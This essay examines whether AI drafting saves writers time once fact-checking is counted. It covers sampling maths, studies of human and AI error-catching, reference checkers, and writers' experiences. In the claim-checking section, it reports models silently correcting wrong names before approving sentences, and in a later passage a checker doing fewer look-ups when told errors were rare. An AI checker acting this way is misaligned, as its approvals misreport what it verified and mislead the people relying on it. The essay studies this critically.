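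Authors usually pay for fact-checking themselves. The journalist Cross (2025) sold a mountain bike to pay for a checker. Carr spent a few hundred dollars on five to ten hours of an assistant's time and did the rest of the checking alone. *The New Yorker* had already checked some of the reporting in Evan Osnos's book on China, so Osnos hired a checker only for parts of the rest. Factual, an agency for freelance checkers, charges $350 to review an annotated chapter and estimate a price range.

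Publishers generally have no contractual duty to check facts, and some deliberately avoid it. A senior nonfiction editor told New York Magazine they had repeatedly heard that the company can't hire a checker because doing so would shift responsibility onto the company. British practice is similar. One editor told The Bookseller that in nearly a decade at a publishing house, they had probably fact-checked ten books at most. A veteran freelancer, also writing in The Bookseller, explains that most publishers' contracts make the author responsible for the soundness of the research. Copyeditors and proofreaders may query what looks wrong, but they aren't paid to check the rest.

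Paying for a fact-check doesn't guarantee an accurate book either. Three fact-checkers worked on *Magic Pill*, Johann Hari's book about weight-loss drugs, and it still contained inaccurate claims about the journalist Jay Rayner.

### Why a spot check is rarely enough

Many editors check only a sample of the facts to save time. One who spoke to The Bookseller used to check roughly 10% of the facts in a manuscript, usually the suspicious ones, and checked more if any were wrong. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) tells students to verify every reference a model generates, but lets them check only 25% of the facts a tool has extracted from papers it was given.

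At a 2% error rate, the 150-claim chapter contains three errors on average. Suppose it contains exactly three, and that a checker picks claims at random and notices every error in the ones they check. The last column gives the highest error rate consistent, at 95% confidence, with finding no errors.

| Claims checked | Chance of missing all three errors | Highest plausible error rate after a clean sample |
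|---|---|---|
| 15 (10%) | 73% | 18% |
| 38 (25%) | 41% | 7.6% |
| 75 (50%) | 12% | 3.9% |
| 150 (all) | 0% | 2.0% |

Checking a small sample of claims will usually reveal that a text has many errors. If 15 of the 150 claims were wrong, a 10% sample would include at least one error about 81% of the time, and the editor would know to check more. But a small sample is poor evidence that a fairly accurate text is accurate enough to print.

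The last column comes from a rule that Lijo takes from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If a model gets a share q of its claims wrong, the chance that k randomly chosen claims are all right is (1 − q)^k. Once that chance falls to 5%, a clean run of k checks is good evidence that the true rate is below q. This happens at about

k = 3 ÷ q.

Showing that a model gets fewer than 1% of claims wrong means checking about 300 claims, twice as many as the chapter contains, and finding no errors. If one is wrong, the number needed rises to about 470. Even with a 1% error rate, the chapter would have a 78% chance of containing at least one error, so the writer would have learned something useful about the model but would still have to check the chapter.

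The same rule applies to whole drafts. In Lijo's example, where a missed error wastes ten hours, checking stops being worthwhile when fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is that low, someone would have to check 352 similar drafts and find no errors. The count applies only to similar work by the same model, so it has to start again when the developer replaces the model.

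A writer who only wants to know about this one chapter needs a different calculation. If the chapter contains a single error, a checker has to go through 143 of its 150 claims for a 95% chance of finding it, so it makes little sense to skip the last seven.

Checking only a sample of claims works better when the writer checks one from each source, since errors may cluster by source. Sampling also works when the stakes are low, such as for background notes that nobody will publish.

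### How many errors people catch

These calculations assume that checkers notice every error in the claims they look at, but people miss some. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people judged answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. On average, 30% of the answers were plausible but wrong. One group had the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and the last saw another model's explanation of the answer.

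Irons and colleagues report the time per answer, the accuracy of the judgements and how often people accepted an answer. These figures imply the following results for every 100 answers, of which 30 are wrong.

| What people saw | Time for 100 answers | Wrong answers caught, of 30 | Right answers rejected, of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 76 minutes | 22 | 6 |
| Three matching paragraphs | 55 minutes | 24 | 11 |
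| AI explanation | 42 minutes | 12 | 1 |

People who saw the explanations were fastest, but they accepted 18 wrong answers out of 30, three times as many as people who saw the paragraphs. They also rarely rejected a right answer, so overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups, and a publisher who looked only at accuracy would miss the extra errors.

A small model wrote the explanations. It was instructed to justify the answer, but participants understood that it would check the answer. A tool that argued both sides might do less harm. The full article worked better for lists and summaries, where the evidence was spread across the text. For a location or a piece of equipment, all three methods were about equally accurate.

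Experts also miss errors in drafts they are about to sign. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors did not adequately address the errors, and that they sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. All but one doctor sent at least one faulty reply, according to Medical Economics. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

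Other medical studies are more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. One reason may be that misheard words often make no sense in context. In simulations of newer AI tools, editing a draft note took 4.5 minutes on average.

A test of a hospital tool is useful because its errors arose naturally, whereas researchers planted the errors in most such experiments. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes 50 drafts that contained six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six doctors who worked from the draft with the invention, five removed it and the least experienced left it in. Most of the omissions were probably unimportant, since doctors writing by hand left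 out the same items 58% of the time.

### What makes people check less

People are less alert to errors in a text that is well written and fully referenced. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating a model's answers missed factual errors because the language was fluent and the answers included citations. As Fahn and Li of the University of Hong Kong point out, polish was at least a rough sign of effort before AI, but it no longer is.

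In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how citations affect trust by attaching none, one or five to a chatbot's answers. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. The experiment shows that people who never open the citations still find them reassuring. Those who opened the citations trusted the answers less, but they may have opened them because they already had doubts, so the experiment doesn't prove that checking lowered their trust.

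A general warning does little to stop people from relying on wrong AI answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to such answers. In one study, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how readily medical students took its advice. Explanations could make people rely more on wrong answers as well as right ones. Sources helped, probably because they made checking easier, and so did descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail. An editor should therefore tell a checker how the model in use tends to fail, for example that it often turns "probably" into a certainty, rather than give a general reminder that AI makes errors.

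People who check a chatbot's answers may still do it badly. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment in which 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but many continued to rely on the chatbot. Those who trusted it most asked it to verify its own answers. Others looked for agreement between sources and counted the chatbot as one of them.

An earlier automated check can have a similar effect. Fahn and Li cite evidence that people check less carefully after an algorithm has been used. If an editor receives a chapter with a note that software found no problems, the chapter may end up less thoroughly checked than if the publisher had never run the software.

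### AI that checks references

Software can search several databases for a reference in seconds, but AI models did very poorly in early tests of checking references. *GhostCite* (2026) gave 13 models with web search 100 references to judge, half of them valid, and they were right only 38% of the time on average. The best model reached 56% by flagging almost every reference, including 88% of the valid ones.

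Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, ran a larger test with 2,526 references, some real and others with faults ranging from a false DOI to an invented title. Newer models did much better, but false alarms remained the main problem. The table applies some of their results to a book with 400 references, eight of them (2%) faulty, which is close to the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated for papers in social science, law and the humanities.

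| Checker | Faulty references caught, of 8 | Sound references flagged, of 392 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 | 20 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.3 | 63 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 7.7 | 187 | 4% |
| A rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9 | 15 | 35% |

GPT-5.1 flagged many valid references because it tended to treat one failed search as proof that a reference was fabricated. Every database lacks some real papers, so a tool should flag a reference only when several databases lack it or when the details conflict. Many models also flagged papers published after their training data ended. Without searching, GPT-5.1 flagged 41% of valid older references and 76% of valid recent ones.

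In the last row, the rule-based program handles the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to the model. Kim and colleagues developed that program alongside the test, so they treat its score as an upper limit. The arrangement is still promising, since the author would have only about 23 flags to look up. An author who must not miss a faulty reference might accept 70 flags from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which would take just over an hour to check at one minute each.

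A program can also check whether cited papers have been retracted, which authors almost never do. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes comparing each cited DOI with the Retraction Watch database, which lists more than 60,000 withdrawn papers. This is useful because a model writing from memory can't tell whether a journal has since retracted a study it cites.

### AI that checks claims

A reference checker can't show whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. For that, a model has to compare the two. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 1,453 sentences, each paired with a passage from the work it cited. About two-thirds of the sentences misrepresented the passage or had no support in it.

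Liu and colleagues report that the models told correct citations from incorrect ones about 95–98% of the time, but this is probably too high. They also report scores of only 0.78 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect, for recognising correct citations, which implies that about 80–92% of the judgements were right. Both sets of figures come from the same answers, so they can't both be accurate.

The models were good at spotting false numbers and passages with no relevant evidence. They often failed to identify overgeneralisation, partial support and wrong names, though a model that mislabelled an error may still have detected that something was wrong. More seriously, their written reasoning showed that they sometimes corrected a wrong name or an odd phrase without comment and then judged the corrected sentence. A model could therefore approve a sentence that names ChatGPT when the source names DeepSeek.

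Liu and colleagues also supplied the right passage each time. In real use, a tool has to find that passage first, and if it has no source, it must rely on what it learned in training. When Iwamoto and colleagues had GPT-5.4 look for wrong words in newspaper articles without giving it any sources, it scored only 52% on a measure that combines the share of errors it found with the share of its flags that were right.

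Some tools read a whole text and comment on anything doubtful. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several models and two commercial review services on them. GPT-5.5 caught the most errors (71), and Reviewer3, one of the commercial services, caught the fewest (30). Litvak also cites a study across eight scientific fields in which the best setup found 71.6% of errors.

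GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper, but its comments take much longer to read than to generate. It made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and roughly seven per paper matched planted errors. Some of the others may also have been valid, since the original papers had flaws of their own, but nobody checked how many were. At two minutes per comment, an author would need about 1.7 hours to go through one paper's list.

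### Errors that several models share

In Litvak's tests, running the same model three times found no additional errors. Combining all the systems raised the total from 71 to 93, so different systems catch partly different errors. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took, and none of the systems mentioned unreported measures.

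A writer should have a different company's model check the draft, since the model that wrote it is likely to approve its own mistakes. Both models may still accept a false claim, as Kelly and colleagues found that different models tend to get the same questions wrong. To look for omissions, the writer can give the checking model both the source and the text and ask what the text leaves out. This check can't identify a missing study that nobody supplied.

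### Errors that software found after people had missed them

The best evidence for automated checks comes from papers that had already passed peer review. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted 4,841 papers in 2025. The company GPTZero then examined them and found fabricated citations in 53, about one in 91. Kim and colleagues report that ICLR, another major conference, used an automated reference checker on submissions for 2026 and rejected papers after confirming the fabrications. ICLR also reported a significant number of false alarms, so the confirmation was essential.

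These cases show that software can look up every reference, a tedious check that reviewers don't normally do, but not that it is better than a careful person. No comparable case is available for tools that judge whether a source supports a claim. The evidence for those tools comes mostly from tests using errors that researchers planted.

### Directing a person's attention with AI

The experiment by Irons and colleagues suggests that the tool should find the evidence and a person should judge it. For each claim, the tool supplies the matching passage. The checker confirms with a text search that the passage is in the document, then reads it and decides whether it supports the claim. At one minute per claim, a person can still judge all 150 claims in 2.5 hours.

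Software verdicts are more useful if the checker sees them only after finishing their own review. The verdicts then can't make that review less careful, and the checker gives any claim the software flags a second look. Flags should only add to the checking, and a clean result from a tool that misses a tenth of unsupported claims doesn't justify skipping any claim.

Suppose the person catches 80% of the errors and the software catches 70%. If their misses were unrelated, only 6% of errors would get past both. If the software caught only errors that the person had already found, 20% would still get through. The real figure is probably between the two, and it will be higher for omissions and distorted summaries, which are hard for both to catch.

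The instructions also affect how much the tool checks. Lijo's AI reviewer looked up fewer figures when told that errors were rare. A writer should tell the tool to check every claim and report which passages it opened, so that the writer doesn't mistake a skipped claim for an approved one.

The same software is useful for the final recheck, when the deadline is near and people are tired. It can compare each quotation in the page proofs with the text of the recorded source and list every difference, including any word that an editor or a model changed after the first check. Most differences will be harmless, such as a changed comma or an ellipsis. For a book with 50 quotations, someone can look through the list in less than an hour.

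## Why some writers gain and others lose

Two writers can use the same model for the same chapter, and one may gain while the other loses. The model takes about the same time for both, but one writer may write much faster without it, know the subject better or have already read the sources. Whether a writer gains also depends on how accurate the text must be, how much of the draft the writer will rewrite, and who deals with the errors that get through.

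### One chapter, two writers

Suppose a fast writer who knows the sources needs 12 hours to write the 3,000-word chapter and another 2.5 hours to check its 150 claims, at one minute each. The writer could instead let a model supply the facts and then spend four minutes per claim, or 10 hours in total, finding sources for them. Or the writer could have the model draft from notes that already give the page for each fact. These times are invented for illustration.

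| | Writing alone | Draft with the model's own facts | Draft from the writer's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | – | 1 | 1 |
| Writing or rewriting | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Checking | 2.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Repair | – | 3 | 1 |
| Total hours | 14.5 | 18 | 8.5 |

The fast writer loses 3.5 hours by relying on the model's facts but saves six hours by giving the model notes. Checking accounts for 7.5 hours of the 9.5-hour difference between the two drafts.

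A slow writer needs 30 hours to write the same chapter and 2.5 to check it, or 32.5 in all. If the other hours stay the same, this writer saves 45% of the time when the model supplies the facts and 74% when it works from notes.

### What would reverse each result

The fast writer would save time if checking took less than 6.5 hours instead of ten. That would happen if more than 70 of the 150 claims came from the writer's notes rather than the model. A more accurate model would not be enough by itself. Even a draft with no errors would take 15 hours, because the writer would still have to check it.

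The gain from notes disappears if rewriting takes more than ten hours instead of four. A writer who wants to replace nearly every sentence could easily need that long. The gain also depends on already having the notes. Some writers work with the sources open and keep the argument in their heads, and typing up full notes just for the model could take the six hours they would have saved.

Whether a slow writer gains depends on why they are slow. Someone who composes slowly will probably revise slowly too. If rewriting takes ten hours instead of four, the draft with the model's facts takes 24 hours, which is still a gain. But if the subject is also new to the writer, checking will take longer as well. At eight minutes per claim, checking takes 20 hours and the total rises to 34, so the writer would have finished sooner without the model. Eight minutes is pessimistic, since the two postgraduates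 who checked AI research answers for Fan and colleagues needed about five.

Another writer may be slow because reading the sources takes 20 of the 30 hours. Supplying notes then saves only four hours, since the writer has to read the sources before making the notes. Skipping the reading would save more time, but Miller's Book Review asks how writers who haven't read their sources can be sure they understand the ideas they attribute to them.

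Any writer looks fast if they skip the check. If the fast writer prompts for an hour, rewrites for four and hands the chapter over, the work takes five hours instead of 14.5. Suppose 2% of the claims are wrong, which puts three errors in the chapter, and the writer would have made none alone. The 9.5 hours saved then exceed the time lost to errors only if each error takes less than 190 minutes, on average, to deal with later. If 10% are wrong, the limit is 38 minutes. A writer who never hears about the errors has no reason to do this calculation.

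### Experience, and skill with the tool

Studies of workers also show larger gains from AI among people with less skill or experience. In the customer-service study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, less-skilled agents gained a lot and the most skilled gained little or nothing. In the Korean survey by Suh and Oh, an extra 20 years of experience went with a time saving 1.92 percentage points smaller. That difference is about 46 minutes in a 40-hour week, or about half the average saving of 3.8%. The workers estimated their own savings, but the direction makes sense because people who already work fast have less time to save.

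But experience also makes checking faster, which could favour experts. A historian who knows which archive holds a record can check in a minute a claim that would take a newcomer an afternoon. So whether experts gain more or less than beginners depends on the balance between faster writing and faster checking, and the answer may differ from chapter to chapter.

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) tested which users gain most. They recruited 179 students at Texas A&M University, mainly engineering undergraduates, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. They randomly assigned each student to use either only the free version of ChatGPT or any resource except a language model. On the exam afterwards, the ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the other group 48%.

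People gained more from ChatGPT if they were skilled at getting useful answers from a model, filtering and checking them, and refining the result. Good grades and prior knowledge of the subject did not predict who gained more. Beginners with this skill benefited especially, much more than beginners without it. The paper's abstract says that the least skilled users had "limited or even negative marginal returns", but the detailed results describe smaller gains rather than losses.

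The trial fits the chapter example in one respect, since a writer who prompts and checks well will spend fewer hours prompting and checking. But the trial measured exam scores after a set amount of study, so it can't show whether skilled users finish a piece of writing sooner. Twenty students left the group without ChatGPT and nine left the group with it, so the two groups that sat the exam may have differed in other ways. Anand and Idan also describe their measure of skill inconsistently, once as the students' own assessment and once as inferred from the students' behaviour.

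Beginners who received a list of topics to study in a suggested order scored 45% with ChatGPT, compared with 38% for those without the list, though this difference could be due to chance. An extra hour of study per day made no difference. A writer new to a subject might likewise get more from an expert's outline than from a longer session with the chatbot.

Students who preferred learning with language models tended to be more skilled with them, but the correlation was only 0.26, so liking a model is weak evidence of being good at using it. Some students were enthusiastic but unskilled, and others were skilled but preferred lectures.

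### What surveys of writers show

The most detailed figures on working writers come from *A.I. and the Writing Profession* (Bernoff, 2025), a survey of 1,190 writing professionals and 291 fiction authors for the agency Gotham Ghostwriters. Of the professionals, 61% used AI at least sometimes. Among these users, 74% said it made them more productive and 2% said it made them less productive. The average reported gain was 31%, equivalent to spending 24% less time on each piece. Of the users, 43% thought the quality of their writing had improved, 49% saw no difference and 9% thought it was worse.

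The most common uses of AI were suggesting titles, searching and brainstorming. While 63% of users had generated text to edit further, only 7% had published generated text without significant editing. The 31% figure is therefore an average over many uses and doesn't measure how much a generated draft saves.

Writers used AI most where factual errors probably matter least. Of people who write opinion and advice pieces to establish someone as an expert, 84% used it, compared with 44% of journalists and 33% of copy editors. Fiction authors who used AI reported an average gain of 57%, perhaps partly because they have fewer facts to check. But only 42% of fiction authors used it, so these users may have been unusually enthusiastic about it.

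Writers who used AI for the most tasks had a median income of $120,100, compared with $73,400 for nonusers. This is weak evidence that AI raises incomes, because the groups do different kinds of work. Occasional users also earned slightly more than regular users with a moderate range of tasks, which would be odd if using AI more raised incomes.

Sponsors and professional groups circulated the survey, so the respondents may not be typical. The gains are also self-reported, and METR's developers felt faster while working more slowly. Only current users answered the productivity question, so it would have missed writers who stopped using AI because it slowed them down. The 2% who said AI made them less productive therefore can't show how often this happens among all writers who try it.

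Surveys from 2026 show that more people are using AI without trusting it to work alone. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* reports a poll in which the share of people who never write with AI fell from 60% to 51% in a year, while the share who use it at least weekly rose from 12% to 17%. Most users were not among the least confident writers. If people with little confidence also tend to write slowly, many of those who could save the most time aren't using AI.

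In a survey of about 300 marketers by the marketing software company Ahrefs, 24% rated AI text above human writing, but only 3% trusted it without human review (Rijo, 2026, *Ahrefs finds 7% of AI-using marketers publish mostly unedited AI content*). A writer who likes a model's prose may still need to set aside time to check it.

NYU Tandon's *Rivalry and Collaboration Attitudes* (2026) describes a survey of 403 professional writers. Those with an instinct to compete with AI, rather than simply embrace it, tended to see long-term benefits, though rivalry alone was not enough. Writers who want to outdo the model may keep practising their own skills, which might explain the link, but a survey can't establish that the attitude caused the benefits. Results from the follow-up to Bernoff's survey, Gotham Ghostwriters' *AI and the Writing Profession Survey 2026* (2026), are due in early 2027.

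### Writers who report large savings

Kevin Roose, a former *New York Times* technology reporter, took about a year to deliver a 448-page book based on more than 150 interviews. He told Entis (*What Writers Who Use AI Want You to Know*, 2026) that it would have taken three to five years without AI. He wrote all the text himself and used AI to transcribe interviews, pick out key details, suggest people to talk to next, search his collected research and arrange events into a timeline.

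Nobody can test that estimate, because Roose didn't also write the book without AI, but a large time saving is plausible. A reporter with 150 recordings spends many hours transcribing them and looking for passages, which the chapter example doesn't count. Roose could also check much of the output against recordings and documents he already had.

Roose got worse results when he asked for judgement. He set up a group of Claude agents to criticise each chapter, and 95% of what they returned was "slop". If each comment took two minutes to read, finding a good one would take 40 minutes on average. Roose thought the useful comments were worth the search, but a writer who can easily consult a good editor might not.

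Alexandra Samuel, a journalist who was stuck on a book about neurodiversity and work, had ChatGPT interview her about each day's pages while she walked. She wrote 52,000 words in ten days. Hardly any of them reached the final version, so the method would look like a failure if judged by usable words, but it got her writing again. Without help, a writer who can't start may never write the chapter, so an estimate of 12 or even 30 hours of unaided work doesn't apply.

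Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, lets the model write sentences. When a paragraph doesn't work, he explains what he dislikes and asks for new versions until he has the meaning he wants. The model wrote much of one finished paragraph. Entis describes the process as painstaking, so it may suit someone who finds it easier to react to a sentence than to begin one. The reporter at Transformer who rewrites almost everything Claude drafts gives a similar reason for using it.

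Alex Heath, who dictates ideas and has Claude write his first drafts, reportedly spends 30 to 40% less time writing. The figure comes from an automated summary of the Wired article, so it is only a rough indication. It is close to the 41% that the fast writer saves with notes, and Heath also starts from material he gathered himself.

### Writers who have given it up

Maggie Appleton, a designer who publishes illustrated essays, gave AI agents samples of her writing and had them write instructions for imitating it. She thought the instructions described her style accurately. But when the agents wrote final prose, "the thing they say is never the thing I actually mean", she told Entis. She doesn't expect better notes to solve this, because she hasn't yet said what she means when she gives the agents her notes.

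In the chapter example, a writer like this would have to rewrite almost everything, and the six-hour gain would disappear. Appleton also objects to AI-written prose because she expects the words she reads to come from a person and wants to offer her readers the same. She still uses AI to find gaps in her research, and it once pointed her to an anthropologist whose work she had studied at university but had not connected with her argument. She also sometimes asks Claude for clearer versions of a sentence she has already written.

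Some writers in Bernoff's survey had rejected the tools more completely. One copy editor had tested them a few times and found them "unreliable, incomplete, and facile". A copy editor's job is to find faults in text, so a tool that adds faults is less useful there than it is to someone who needs ideas for a headline. However, a few tests with an early model may not be a fair trial of current ones.

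Regular users had similar complaints. A copywriter who used ChatGPT every week found that it sometimes invented the conclusions of published studies, and a medical writer who used AI daily had to check everything it produced. Medical writers have to check their facts carefully anyway, so checking AI's output adds less work for them than for someone who would have taken each fact straight from a source.

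Many nonusers have reasons for avoiding AI that saving time would not address. In the survey, 94% of nonusers were very or extremely concerned that AI companies train models on copyrighted work without permission, compared with 61% of the heaviest users. A writer who refuses AI for that reason may know that it would save time.

The essay *Why you should almost never use AI to write anything* falls between the two groups. It accepts that having a model write is much faster and easier, but argues that the disadvantages outweigh this. It approves of AI for transcription, searching and feedback, and even for rewriting a passage if a person deliberately accepts or rejects each edit. Roose and Appleton work in much the same way, although one reports an enormous saving and the other mostly describes what failed.

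### Costs that a clock misses

A writer's log doesn't include the time other people spend. Bernoff's 50% surcharge puts a price on some of the extra editing, but an author can also end up checking a publisher's work. The A.V. Club's *How AI tools are souring relationships between publishers and authors*, which summarizes a *Wired* article, describes a novelist who found invented quotations from their novel in the publisher's marketing copy.

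Readers also lose. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* reports that the number of new e-books rose from about 100,000 a month in 2020–22 to more than 300,000 by late 2025, while their average quality fell. The journalist Kashmir Hill found an error-filled, AI-generated biography of herself on Amazon, according to The Week's *When bots write books* (2026). Its supposed author had published nine other books in the same week.

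The fall in quality is less certain than the rise in the number of books. The study measured quality mainly by how many reader ratings a book received. If the number of books triples and the number of readers doesn't, the average book will get fewer ratings even if it is as good as before. Readers can ignore most bad books, but this is harder with nonfiction because someone who buys a biography usually can't tell which facts are wrong.

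Writers don't necessarily benefit from the time AI saves them. In Bernoff's survey, 40% of freelancers and people at small agencies said AI had reduced their income, and 7% said it had increased it. Among the heaviest users, 31% reported a loss and 25% a gain. Clients may offer half as much for a draft if they know it takes half as long, though some of the lost income probably came from clients who stopped hiring writers.

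Writers can also lose money when others suspect them of using AI. The Week reports that Jerry Falade lost a book deal worth more than $2 million after concerns about AI, although he says he used it only for research. Writers can reduce this risk by keeping drafts and notes that show how the text developed, but these may not satisfy a publisher.

Loss of voice is harder to measure. VandeHei often accepts Claude's phrases as readily as a human editor's, although he finds its text less direct than his own. Even among the heaviest users in Bernoff's survey, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI makes writing blander. The obvious remedy is to rewrite, and any comparison of writing with and without AI should include the hours this takes. Some texts, such as a list of museum opening times, don't need a personal voice.

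A writer who uses AI may also learn less. Willison (2026) quotes Bruce Schneier, a security expert who has students write policy memos because outlining, drafting and revising develop critical thinking. Schneier warns that those skills will atrophy without practice. This is a teacher's opinion rather than the result of a trial, but the loss he describes is real for anyone who writes partly to understand a subject. An author who skips that work may find the next chapter harder to write, and a log of the first chapter would not record that difficulty.

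In Anand and Idan's trial, students who studied with ChatGPT scored higher on average, but they were asking questions and trying to learn, not having a model write a memo for them. Entis tries to keep that benefit by writing an outline and a rough draft before she uses AI. When tired or short of time, she has relied on it too much and ended up with words that sounded good but lacked a clear argument.

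### A test for one writer

Writers can measure their own gain or loss by choosing at random when to use AI. The programmer Mike Judge, quoted in Kling's *AI and Software Productivity*, tried this. He estimated how long each task would take by hand, tossed a coin to decide whether to use AI, and recorded when he started and finished. After six weeks he couldn't tell whether AI sped him up or slowed him down, and calculated that he would need another four months of data. The median result was 21% slower with AI, according to the passage quoted in jmason.ie's *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025), but that could have been chance.

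A writer could adapt the method like this:

1. Choose pieces of similar length and difficulty and put them in pairs. Decide what counts as finished.
2. Estimate how long each piece would take without AI, and write the estimate down.
3. Toss a coin for each pair to decide which piece gets AI. Don't swap them afterwards or drop a piece that seems unsuitable.
4. Log every minute of research, note-taking, prompting, waiting, checking, repair and rewriting, including failed attempts. Add the editor's time.
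5. Put both pieces in the same format and have someone who doesn't know which is which check every claim.
6. Compare the minutes and the errors, including those from pieces that went badly.

The writer should use the same model and method throughout. If the writer drafted some pieces from notes and others from facts the model supplied, the average would combine a gain with a loss and might show no difference. Book authors can pair short sections instead of chapters, as long as writing one doesn't supply the research for the other.

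A writer who counts only which piece in each pair was faster needs at least six pairs to get convincing evidence that one method is faster. If AI made no difference, the chance that the same method would be faster in all six is 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3%. With five pairs, it is about 6%. Five out of six isn't convincing, because a result at least that lopsided, in either direction, would happen by luck about 22% of the time.

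Using the actual minutes gives more information. A standard approximation for the number of pieces needed in each group is

16 × (s ÷ d)²,

where d is the true difference in time and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the time varies from piece to piece. Both are percentages of the average time. This number gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of seeing one that isn't there. The table gives the total for both groups, with the smaller numbers rounded up because the formula is too optimistic for small samples.

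| True difference in time | Pieces needed if times vary by 40% | Pieces needed if times vary by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 34 | 12 |
| 20% | 128 | 34 |
| 10% | about 500 | 128 |

With the estimates from step 2, the writer can compare how far each piece ran over or under its expected time, so a piece that took a long time because it was long doesn't look slow. If this cuts the variation from 40% to 20%, the writer needs about a quarter as many pieces. About 12 would be enough to detect the fast writer's 41% saving with notes, and about 24 to detect the 24% loss with the model's facts.

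Differences in accuracy take far longer to detect than differences in time. With 15 claims per piece, 12 pieces, six with each method, provide only 90 claims per method. If the checker finds no errors in the 90 claims from the AI pieces, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. Telling a 2% error rate from a 4% one would take about 1,140 claims, or 76 pieces, per method, so the writer should keep counting errors after the timing result is clear.

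A columnist who writes one piece a week could finish a 12-piece test in three months. A 128-piece test would take almost two and a half years, and by then the model would be out of date. If 12 carefully estimated pieces show no clear difference between the methods, a saving as large as 40% is unlikely, and the writer can reasonably choose the method that produces the better text.
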